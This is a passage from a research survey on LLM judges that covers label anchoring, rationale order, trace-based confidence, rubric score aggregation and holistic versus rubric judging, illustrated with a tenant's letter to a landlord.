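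| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 / 750 | 168 / 867 | 58 / 68 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 / 1,000 | 142 / 805 | 50 / 51 |

The labels had a large effect on the direct verdicts. Thinking about criteria first didn't prevent it, but locked notes almost removed it. When the original labels replaced the swapped ones, judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts based on locked notes, compared with 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts and a similar share of those based on criteria.

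The swapped labels gave a more confusing result. A judge that favours the language model's label should have moved towards the second summary, but judges giving direct verdicts chose the first in 750 to 1,000 cases. Tapwal and colleagues call this negligible anchoring to the labels in one place and strong anchoring in another, so it is poor evidence that verdicts follow a false label when it moves to the other summary.

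To study the explanations separately, they took the pairs whose verdict stayed the same when the labels were swapped. They used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, to test whether each explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the opposite one. It was closer to the favoured label in about 43% of cases for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three. Even Mistral's explanations were closer to the opposite description more often, and there is no matching figure for unlabelled pairs, so these results don't show that the explanations followed the label.

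They also report that explanations changed a lot while the verdict stayed the same, with an average drift of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

A drift of 0.75 would mean a similarity of −0.5, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same choice between the same texts. It seems certain that the wording changed somewhat, but how much is doubtful.

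Clearer evidence comes from tests that altered the style of one summary but kept its content. The table shows the share of explanations that matched the alteration, for example by treating padding as useful detail:

| Change to one summary | Direct | Criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant text added | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| More confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

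Criteria made the explanations worse here. A judge that has to comment on completeness and fluency can easily describe padding as completeness and a confident tone as fluency. Criteria such as C1 and C2 leave less room for this, but C5, which requires a suitable tone, might have the same problem.

Proof-Before-Preference did best throughout, partly because it returned a tie for 82% to 94% of the pairs. Ties were usually right in this dataset, but a judge that nearly always returns a tie will rarely be swayed by labels, even if it can't tell good summaries from bad ones. Pairs with the same content can't show whether Proof-Before-Preference has this problem.

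Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Resisting irrelevant labels is necessary for a reliable explanation but doesn't prove that it is faithful. They tested only summaries, gave no confidence intervals and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Their measures of explanations depend on the scoring software, and people have not yet validated those measures. Locked notes also require extra steps and lead to more ties.

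### Rationale first or verdict first

A language model writes its output in order, so a written rationale can influence the verdict only if the model writes it before the verdict. That influence can make the verdict better or worse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested both orders with two judges that applied rubrics to medical and scientific answers. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then audited each judgement. It received the answer, the criterion, the rationale and the verdict, and decided whether the rationale supported the verdict:

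consistency rate = judgements whose rationale supports the verdict / all judgements audited

The inconsistency rate was higher in seven of eight settings when the verdict came first, and also in seven of eight when the verdict was true-or-false rather than a score from 0 to 10. Asking about all criteria in one call substantially lowered the rate for the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, but had mixed effects for GPT-OSS-20B. The auditor counted vague rationales as inconsistent, so the rate combines contradictions with lack of detail. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) avoids this by recording "contradiction" and "unclear" separately.

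Higher consistency with the verdict first would be expected if the judge were rationalising, since it only has to find words that fit a decision it has already written down. The result is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. However, putting the verdict first also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken rationale and then follow it. With the verdict first, judges recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but fewer of those it failed.

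Other experiments instead support putting the reason before the verdict. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), three models reviewed code that describes computer chips, and this order raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. In 15 of the responses that gave the verdict first, the model declared correct code faulty, then worked through the logic and concluded that the code was fine. All 15 verdicts were right when the reason came first. Telling the models to trace the logic carefully did not help if they still had to give the verdict first.

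Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges that wrote a rationale before each verdict with judges that wrote none. Rationales improved agreement with human preferences by 1.4 points when the judge assessed all criteria in one call and reduced it by 1.5 points when it assessed each criterion in a separate call. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the two possible preferences and to ties. Much of the gain came from three weak judges, which also returned readable verdicts more often when they wrote rationales. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that removing the explanation hurt weaker models most on difficult cases, while a few of the best models stayed stable or improved slightly.

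The best order for the rationale and the verdict probably depends on the task. Tracing a circuit takes several steps, and a judge that gives its verdict first has to guess the result. Deciding whether "consider my options" is a legal threat takes little reasoning, so writing the rationale first helps less and may lead the judge into an error. Many current models also reason in hidden text before they answer, so the order of the visible fields may matter less. An evaluator can test both orders on a sample of letters that people have already marked.

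Asking an LLM judge for a rationale can change its verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives this as one reason to doubt that models explain themselves faithfully, because a faithful explanation requires a decision separate from the act of explaining it.

### Using the trace to estimate confidence

An unfaithful rationale can still help to predict errors. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, developed a method for judges that check claims against a source document, such as claims about a job applicant against a CV. The judge lists the claims, checks each one and then gives a verdict. VERDI takes this written trace and calculates three signals without calling the judge again:

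step-verdict alignment = steps that agree with the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

claim-level margin = claims on the majority side / all claims

evidence grounding = quoted text found in the source / all quoted text

The last signal is a looser form of the quote check that accepts a quote if at least 80% of its words match. A simple statistical model computes one confidence score from the three signals and surface features, such as the length of the trace and the number of words like "however" and "unclear".

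Suppose a judge checks three sentences of a letter for legal threats, finds a threat only in the last, and correctly returns "not met" for C3. Two of its three steps found nothing wrong, so the alignment is only 1/3. A correct verdict can therefore have low alignment, especially when one bad sentence is enough to fail a criterion. VERDI's statistical model can partly correct for this if its training data contain similar cases.

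Qi and colleagues measured how well the score separates right from wrong verdicts using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three public datasets, VERDI reached 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 with three Qwen models. On three rubrics at Indeed, the job site where they work, human review of the least certain 17% to 23% of verdicts would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

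It is less clear that the structure of the reasoning explains VERDI's performance. On Indeed's data, the surface features alone did about as well as the full method (0.84 against 0.83), while the structural signals alone reached only 0.72. The surface features didn't generalize to other kinds of text, though. VERDI also failed on a rubric about exaggerated promises, scoring 0.46, so it may be of little use for a criterion like C5.

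The main limit of a confidence score based on contradictions is that it will miss most errors the judge makes consistently. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8. In these cases, the judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned coherently from its mistake.

### Checking a reason on its merits

Readers can assess a reason without knowing what caused the verdict, so rationales are still useful even though the experiments with labels seem to undermine them. Anyone can compare the rationale for C3 with the closing sentence, check whether it describes the sentence correctly, and decide whether that is enough for "met". The argument is no weaker if a label prompted the judge to look for it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly defines a justification's value by whether a reader can use it to tell if the answer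 is correct, regardless of the model's actual reasoning.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) uses explanations of denied requests to show why it matters which question we ask about a stated reason. In one example, a family applies for public housing with assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. A model explains only that the family's assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be denied again because it still owns the home.

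Arunkumar had 20 models explain denials under seven sets of rules and computed exactly whether changing the facts in each explanation could reverse the decision. Three LLM judges then each rated 2,800 explanations from cases with several grounds for denial. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings barely distinguished explanations that could help the applicant from those that couldn't (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

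Most of the reasons were true, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong to call them correct. But their ratings were close to chance at identifying the explanations that named a real ground for the denial. Asking about consequences probably works better because the judge also has to consider the other rules. The study used only three judges, and a language model extracted the reasons from each explanation, with one person checking a sample.

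The same kind of question could help reviewers check rationales. Suppose a letter threatens the landlord with court in one sentence and mentions a lawyer's claim in another, and the rationale for "not met" cites only the first sentence. That reason is true and is enough to support the verdict. A reviewer who asks "Would the letter meet C3 without this sentence?" will also find the second threat, which a developer needs to know about before fixing the chatbot.

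Checking a reason on its merits still can't show whether the judge treats similar letters alike. If the label "Written by an expert" decides close cases, an unlabelled letter with the same closing sentence may get "not met" and an equally sensible rationale. A reviewer who reads either record alone will find nothing wrong, but the chatbot whose letter had no label will lose marks unfairly. The evaluator can prevent this bias by removing such labels from the prompt, as the information boundary requires. Features of the letter itself, such as its length or confident tone, have to stay, so the evaluator can only vary them to test their influence.

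The reply is also weakest in close cases, where reviewers most need help, because the judge can write a plausible rationale for either verdict and the reader normally sees only one. A developer who wants to correct a biased judge needs to know what caused its verdicts, which a good argument for them may not reveal. Whether rationales help people find errors is a separate empirical question.

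## Turning verdicts into a score

For Response A, "met" was only narrowly the better verdict on C3. Suppose the judge takes the stricter view and returns "not met", and a second chatbot answers the same message with Response B, a letter that makes no threat but is 131 words long.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The letter is under 120 words | Met | Not met |
| C2. It asks for a repair by Friday | Met | Met |
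| C3. It contains no threat of legal action | Not met | Met |
| C4. It says since when the heating has been off | Met | Met |
| C5. Its tone suits a letter from a tenant to a landlord | Met | Met |

The verdicts are now fixed, but either letter can come out ahead depending on the rule that combines them.

### Counting and weighting

The simplest rule is the share of criteria met:

score = criteria met / all criteria

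Both letters score 4/5, or 80%. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a benchmark of real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The judge answers only yes or no for each criterion, and code computes the share of criteria met across the whole benchmark. A conversation with 20 criteria therefore counts four times as much as one with five. Scoring a new model costs about $2.10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

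A weighted sum lets some criteria count more than others:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

| Weights | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4/5 | 4/5 | None |
| C3 counts double | 4/6 | 5/6 | B |
| C1 counts double | 5/6 | 4/6 | A |

Either choice is defensible. A threat could damage the tenant's relationship with the landlord. A dozen extra words seem harmless unless the tenant has to paste the letter into an online form that cuts off longer messages.

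Weights can also be negative, for behaviour a response should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version in which code divides the points by the total of the positive weights only and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If C3 became the penalty "Contains a threat of legal action", worth minus one point, Response A would have 4 − 1 = 3 points out of 4 and Response B would also have 3. Both scores would fall from 80% to 75% because the criterion is phrased as a penalty.

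Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad responses by a wider margin on one criterion than on another. If the judge scores the word limit as 0 or 100 but tone only between 60 and 80, the word limit can move the total five times as much.

### Hard rules first

In a weighted sum, a response can make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria. A letter that never asks for a repair could still score 80%. ReVeR limits this by putting hard rules ahead of principles:

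S = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

Principle scores run from 0 to 100, so dividing by 101 keeps the second term below 1, and even perfect principle scores can't make up for one missed hard rule. In Liu and Wang's example, the user wanted a college recommendation with at least 15 letter p's. One response had 16, met three hard rules and got 10 for the only principle, so it scored 3 + 10/101 = 3.10. The other had 13, met two hard rules and got 0 for the principle, so it scored 2.00.

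In the tenant's rubric, C1 to C3 are hard rules, and C4 and C5 would be principles because the tenant never stated them as requirements. Each letter meets two hard rules, so the principles decide. If both letters get 90 for C4, and A gets 70 for tone and B gets 80, the scores are:

A: 2 + 160/202 = 2.79

B: 2 + 170/202 = 2.84

B wins because of ten points for tone, which the tenant never mentioned. If the judge had swapped the two tone scores, A would have won.

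Responses tied on the hard rules in 41% to 42% of the pairs in Liu and Wang's tests. The principles then favoured the preferred response in 58% to 59% of those ties, which is slightly better than chance. The rule also treats all hard rules as equally important, so it can't determine whether a threat is worse than a dozen extra words.

A stricter approach makes some criteria essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole score to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more. If C1 to C3 were essential, both letters would get zero, the same score as a blank page.

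### Graphs of conditions

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible system. A language model turns the rubric into a graph before receiving a response. Some nodes hold criteria, which the judge assesses separately. Others hold operations that rescale a score, combine several scores, or apply a cap or veto. Code runs the operations in a fixed order, and a final rule converts the result into a score or a preference.

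For the tenant, a graph could average the five verdicts and then cap the score at 60% if C3 fails. Response A would get 60% and Response B 80%. Applying the cap to C1 instead would reverse the scores. A graph can also handle criteria that depend on each other, which simple sums handle poorly, according to *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026). For example, a graph could withhold credit for tone from a letter that doesn't ask for anything.

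Chen and colleagues compared their graphs with a weighted sum of the same verdicts on four datasets. The graphs exactly matched the reference score more often, by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points, but on two of the datasets the weighted sum was more often within one point of the reference. The graph version also had its own rule for rounding to the five-point scale, which may explain part of the gain.

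Other evidence on whether better aggregation helps is mixed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) also kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, and found no consistent improvement from either a hierarchy or an alternative weighting method. The learned weights in *Support Vector Rubrics* made a large difference, but they relied on human preferences that a rubric writer working from a single request doesn't have.

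### Why the arithmetic belongs in code

Code always produces the same score from the same verdicts. If the prompt instead describes the scoring rule and asks the judge for the total, the judge might skip a condition, apply the steps in the wrong order or enforce a cap only sometimes, as Chen and colleagues warn. The judge in *The Last Human-Written Paper* made a similar error when it rounded scores up past the acceptance threshold. With code, a critic who disagrees with a weight can also change it and see whether the result changes, without running the judge again.

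*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply a simple rule to verdicts that are already correct. Each prompt showed which of two responses did better on each of five criteria. A response won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the model had to answer that the result was undetermined. The prompt banned weights and majority votes.

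Six open models with no reasoning step got all 2,566 clear wins and all 289 exact ties right, but they broke the rule by naming a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In a separate test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. Reasoning models can evidently follow a rule this simple, so for them the better argument for calculating the score in code is that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

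Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, use code for the verdicts as well as the total. A language model translates each criterion into a Python function once, and the functions then score every response without a judge:

score = Σ pᵢfᵢ / Σ pᵢmᵢ

Here pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, fᵢ is the function's score and mᵢ is the function's maximum score. The denominator includes only criteria with positive points, as in the version with penalties. The functions can contain conditions, so a penalty for recommending amoxicillin can apply only if the user mentions a penicillin allergy.

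Dhole and colleagues measured how often each method chose the better of two responses:

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (chat) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% | 0.74 s |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% | 1.69 s |
| Code written by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48% | 82% | 75% | 0.009 s |
| Best of nine code versions | 53% | 91% | 75% | Varies |

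Gemini's code ran 192 times faster than the judge with written criteria and was more accurate on two of the three benchmarks. The last row overstates performance because it uses the best version for each benchmark, chosen after the results were known, and ArgQuality had only 94 test examples. The written criteria might also have done better with another judge. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, reached 90% on ArgQuality when it gave scores from 1 to 10 instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

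Much of the code relies on surface features. GPT-5.5's program for judging arguments includes lists of words such as "because" and "therefore", so a writer could probably gain points by adding them to a bad argument. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge the risk of gaming, and they also found a function by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts added up to 19. Anyone who reads the code can find such mistakes. C3 still needs a judge for the tenant's letters.

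### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

Code can apply any weights to the two letters, but the tenant's rubric doesn't contain any. Pan and colleagues give a test for whether this matters. For each criterion, let xᵢ be +1 if only Response A meets it, −1 if only Response B does, and 0 if there is no difference. The difference between the two scores is then proportional to:

Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁ − w₃

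The rubric determines a winner only if this sum has the same sign for every set of weights that the rubric allows. Here the sum is positive if C1 matters more and negative if C3 does, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. A judge that names one anyway has added its own value judgement, which Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion" if the judge doesn't state it. The term describes the judge's output, not its internal reasoning.

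The overall choice is often a majority vote across the criteria. The six models without reasoning chose the same response in both presentation orders 577 times, and each time they chose the one that did better on more criteria, although the prompt had banned that rule.

A stronger judge, GPT-6.1-sol, read the full responses in 200 conflicts, each in both orders. It never named a winner when the prompt stated the rule. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those 176 it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. It rarely named a winner when each response was better on one criterion (8 of 148 cases), but nearly always did when the split was four to one (23 of 24). The tenant's letters are split one to one, so this judge would probably leave them undecided.

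A judge that prefers a response because it wins on four criteria out of five should say that it weighted them equally. The fifth criterion could be the safety of a drug dose, and a reader can't object to equal weighting if the judge doesn't mention it. Counting criteria is, however, a natural way to give the overall assessment that the open prompt asked for. These tasks are artificial, with a typical criterion being whether the response contains a required word, and the problem may be smaller elsewhere. On ordinary chat responses, GPT-6.1-sol stated its assumption in 29 of the 36 conflicts where it named a winner.

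Pan and colleagues propose that evaluators first use code to check whether the verdicts and any declared priorities determine a winner. If they don't, the evaluator can leave the comparison undecided or add and record an assumption, such as "C3 matters more than C1". The evaluator should then check separately how often the results match the judgements of the people they are meant to represent.

### Tests on human scores

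The separate check is necessary because a rule can work perfectly even when the verdicts it's applied to are wrong. Pan and colleagues showed this without an LLM judge. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. They applied the same rule as before, under which a winner can't be worse on any criterion.

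When the rule used a person's own verdicts on the criteria, it contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6%. When it used the average verdicts of the other three people, it contradicted that preference in 780, or 28.8%. A follow-up test using a single other person's verdicts gave a similar result (29.9%), so averaging wasn't the cause. The 0.6% figure may be low partly because people wanted their own answers to be consistent, but the gap is still large.

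This suggests that disagreement about individual criteria can matter more than the choice of formula. It does in the tenant's case, because if the judge considers Response A's closing sentence harmless, A meets all five criteria and beats B under any positive weights.

LLM judges have the same problem. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses for which all four people agreed that each response was better on something, and gave them to four reasoning models with the explicit rule. The models still named a winner in 36% to 86% of their valid answers. Each time, they had applied the rule correctly to their own verdicts, but those verdicts didn't contain the conflict that the people saw.

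A second dataset, HUMAINE, has human verdicts on four criteria, including one for trust, ethics and safety. The strict rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of the decided cases where that person had a preference. To decide more cases, Pan and colleagues then allowed trade-offs between the criteria, with any weights between 20% and 40% for each. This added the cases where one response won on three criteria and lost on one. Coverage rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the error rate among the added cases was 3.9%.

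The result also depended on the permitted weights. When Pan and colleagues allowed the trust, ethics and safety criterion up to 55% of the total weight, 238 of the 756 added cases became undecided again. In these cases the winner was worse on that criterion, which could now outweigh the other three combined.

### Who chooses the weights

A rubric writer could settle the tenant's case by assigning weights along with the criteria. In *From Structure to Validity*, for example, the model that writes the rubric also rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. Moving this discretion from the judge to the rubric writer is worthwhile because a writer who hasn't seen the letters can't choose weights to favour one of them, and a reader can see and dispute the weights.

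The writer still has discretion, though. The tenant wrote "Keep it under 120 words and don't threaten legal action" but didn't say which request matters more. The writer can attach a source quote to C1 and to C3, but not to the choice to give C3 a 5 and C1 a 4. If the same model reversed those numbers on another day, the other letter would win with the same verdicts.

Graphs written by a model have this problem too. Chen and colleagues have the model write a new graph for each case and accept the first one that passes an automatic check. The check can detect a broken connection but not a cap that fails to reflect what the user wanted. Across six runs, overall agreement with the reference scores varied little, but this doesn't show how often individual scores changed.

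Human developers also have to choose weights without firm grounds. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) scores financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria with a fixed formula, and discloses that its constants "were set by judgment". But its developers chose them once for the whole benchmark, so critics have one set of numbers to examine, whereas a model that writes new weights for every request makes that choice thousands of times.

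Equal weights don't avoid the issue, because the writer also chooses how many criteria to include. Adding a second, overlapping criterion about legal threats would have the same effect as doubling C3's weight.

An evaluator can treat weights like criteria and record whether the user stated each one, the rubric writer inferred it, or it has no basis in the request. Code can then double each weight in turn and report whether the winner changes. For the tenant's letters it does, so the evaluator should report that each letter meets four of five criteria, with A failing on the threat and B on length. If the evaluator needs a winner, it is best to ask the tenant which of those two criteria matters more.

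## Rubric scores compared with holistic judgements

An evaluator could avoid the problem of missing weights by showing a judge both letters and asking which is better. The judge would then weigh the threat against the extra words without stating how much each one counts. The decision would be harder to check but could be more accurate.

### The case for holistic judgement

Quality can depend on how the parts of a text fit together. Suppose a third chatbot writes Response C, a polite 110-word letter mostly about the cold winter. It says when the heating failed and asks for a repair by Friday, but the request is in the middle of a long sentence about the weather. The letter meets all five criteria, yet a housing adviser would notice immediately that a busy landlord might miss the request.

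The evaluator could add a criterion about the prominence of the request only after reading Response C, and the next letter may have another fault that nobody predicted. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this objection to education research, including D. Royce Sadler's 2009 paper on preset grading criteria. A rubric directs attention to the qualities its author thought of, so it can miss others that experienced assessors recognise but find hard to list. In legal work, these might include persuasiveness or strategic judgement. Nagl adds that an expert who isn't bound by an answer key can recognise a defensible solution that the key doesn't include.

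There is a separate argument for comparing texts in pairs. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone observed that people discriminate between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Comparative judgement builds on this by collecting many pairwise choices and converting them into a scale, usually with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Here θ is a text's estimated strength. Two texts of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 0.7 raises the stronger text's chance to about 67%. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which this method was less demanding for assessors than rubric scoring and more reliable for complex work such as essays.

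But Thurstone's argument doesn't support every holistic judgement. The judge that gave Response A an 8 had no second letter to compare it with, so the score had the disadvantages of a holistic judgement without the benefit of a comparison.

### The case for rubrics

The main argument for a rubric is that it fixes the standard before anyone sees the response. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from educational testing, that a score is the conclusion of an argument, so the test's designers must specify in advance what they want to measure, what would count as evidence of it and how they will evaluate that evidence. A holistic judge can instead form an impression and then choose reasons that fit. It might call Response B too long because its overall impression of the letter is poor, and overlook the length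 of another letter that it rates highly, whereas C1 applies the same length limit to both.

A rubric can also help human graders agree. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which grades for the same script spanned 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on 34 HealthBench criteria was within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other, whereas a model judge that scored legal answers for general correctness correlated with experts at only 0.02 to 0.08. The tasks differ, so this contrast is only suggestive.

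Supporters of rubrics can also use Response C to argue for them. If the adviser can explain why the letter is bad, the explanation can become a criterion in the next version of the rubric. Without an explanation, the chatbot's developer has nothing to fix or dispute. This is a good argument for writing reasons down, but it leaves the current score too high.

### Lawyers scoring and comparing drafts

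The strongest experimental result for holistic judgement comes from *JudgmentBench*. Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, at an excellent, good or intermediate level. Each prompt set the level for six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the drafts. For each task, a lawyer either compared three drafts in pairs or scored them with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

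| Measure | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Comparisons in which the better draft won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference looks larger in the first row than it is for a single judgement, because the correlation is calculated after pooling many lawyers' judgements on each task. Even a modest tendency to prefer the better draft can then produce the right order. With three levels and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The second row shows individual judgements, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Pairs still did better, but a single lawyer's choice was wrong about a third of the time.

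Length explains much of the advantage. The better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the worse draft with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share who preferred the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, the two figures can be written as:

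0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. If the drafts were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time, a little above the rubric's 54.2%. However, the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

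A judge that prefers longer legal memos isn't necessarily biased, because a longer memo may cover more risks. The same preference would be a serious fault when judging the tenant's letters, since the tenant asked for a short one.

The rubrics also seem to have been a poor match for the experiment. When Yang and colleagues compared drafts of different quality on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better draft more often scored higher. This suggests the rubrics measured some of the intended difference but mostly checked things that all the drafts did equally well. Nagl similarly objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are good at detecting those differences.

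The lawyers' advantage with pairs was smallest among the most senior, who should have the most expertise they can't put into words. It is therefore also doubtful that pairs helped by letting the lawyers use such expertise. Comparing pairs may just be an easier task, which would explain the advantage at least as well.

LLM judges showed the same pattern. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested put the drafts in the intended order more often when comparing pairs than when scoring with rubrics. For GPT-5.4, part of the problem was the scoring rule. Better drafts earned more points for what they contained, but deductions for faults cancelled the gain. Removing the deductions substantially improved GPT-5.4's rubric results but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

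### A rubric with a single grade

*JudgmentBench* changed several things at once. Unlike the lawyers who compared pairs of drafts, those who used a rubric had a written standard, gave separate scores and judged each draft on its own. A study of law exams makes it easier to tell which of these differences matters.

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's grades with professors' grades on 205 final exam scripts in four subjects at leading US law schools. Without guidance, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80, depending on the exam. With the professor's detailed rubric, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.93.

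Nagl reports that scoring each element of the rubric separately did not improve results further, nor did using the rubric to compare scripts in pairs. The benefit therefore came from telling the judge what to look for, and a single grade was enough to get it. A holistic judge with a good rubric may be as accurate as one that gives itemised verdicts, though its grade is harder to check.

The professor wrote the rubric and gave the benchmark grades, so the rubric could convey that professor's preferences. A model that writes a rubric for the tenant has no comparable source apart from the message. When a professor regraded one question, the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

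*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a rubric from that of a reference answer by testing LLM judges on German law exams with a sample solution, a grading scheme, both or neither. By Nagl's account, the grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, and the two together helped most. Its weighted kappa rose from 0.31 with neither to 0.60 with both on criminal-law scripts, and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public-law scripts. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and the sample had only 71 criminal-law and 16 public-law scripts, so it isn't safe to assume that more guidance always helps.

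### Splitting the answer or splitting the standard

A judge can itemise by going through the response claim by claim, or by going through the standard and looking for each requirement in the response.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested both approaches. In every condition, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The conditions differed in what the judge had to list before deciding. The holistic prompt asked the judge to consider correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style, but told it not to split the answer into claims.

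Zhang used 200 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several short answers, QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the judges:

| What the judge listed | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA | Tokens per ASQA judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 475 |
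| Nothing (holistic) | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 410 |
| Claims in the reference | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Both | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, the holistic judge was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the judge that split the answer, across four models. The judge that split the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic judge, across the three models tested with it.

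This is probably because a list of an answer's claims can't include what the answer leaves out. If a tenant's letter to the landlord mentions only the date the heating failed, a judge that checks each statement in the letter will find nothing wrong, while one that starts from the tenant's requests will notice that the letter doesn't ask for a repair. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer into claims and 87% when it split the reference instead. In a smaller test, explicitly asking for completeness did not close the gap between the answer-splitting and holistic prompts.

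Splitting the answer was more useful on TruthfulQA, where wrong answers contradict the reference instead of omitting part of it. Splitting was at least as accurate as the holistic prompt for all four models, and significantly more accurate for two.

These results depend on how Zhang defined a right verdict. The incomplete answers contained exactly half of the reference's answers, so a judge that went through the reference nearly repeated the test that had produced the labels. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, splitting the answer came first for every model and splitting the reference came last. Splitting the answer beat holistic judging by only one or two answers, and only one person did the labelling. Still, the reversal is a warning that a judge that requires everything in a reference will penalise good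 answers if the reference contains more than the user needs.

### When judges agree on a ranking

In Prosa, the Portuguese chat benchmark, Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared separate verdicts on each criterion with a single score from 1 to 10. The holistic judge also read the full list of criteria, so the two methods differed mainly in the form of the verdict. Three judges from different developers each ranked 16 models.

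The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models when they used single holistic scores, but to 14 when they gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The holistic rankings were still similar overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.986 between judges, and many of the disagreements were between neighbouring models. However, the Gemini judge ranked a Gemini model first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first.

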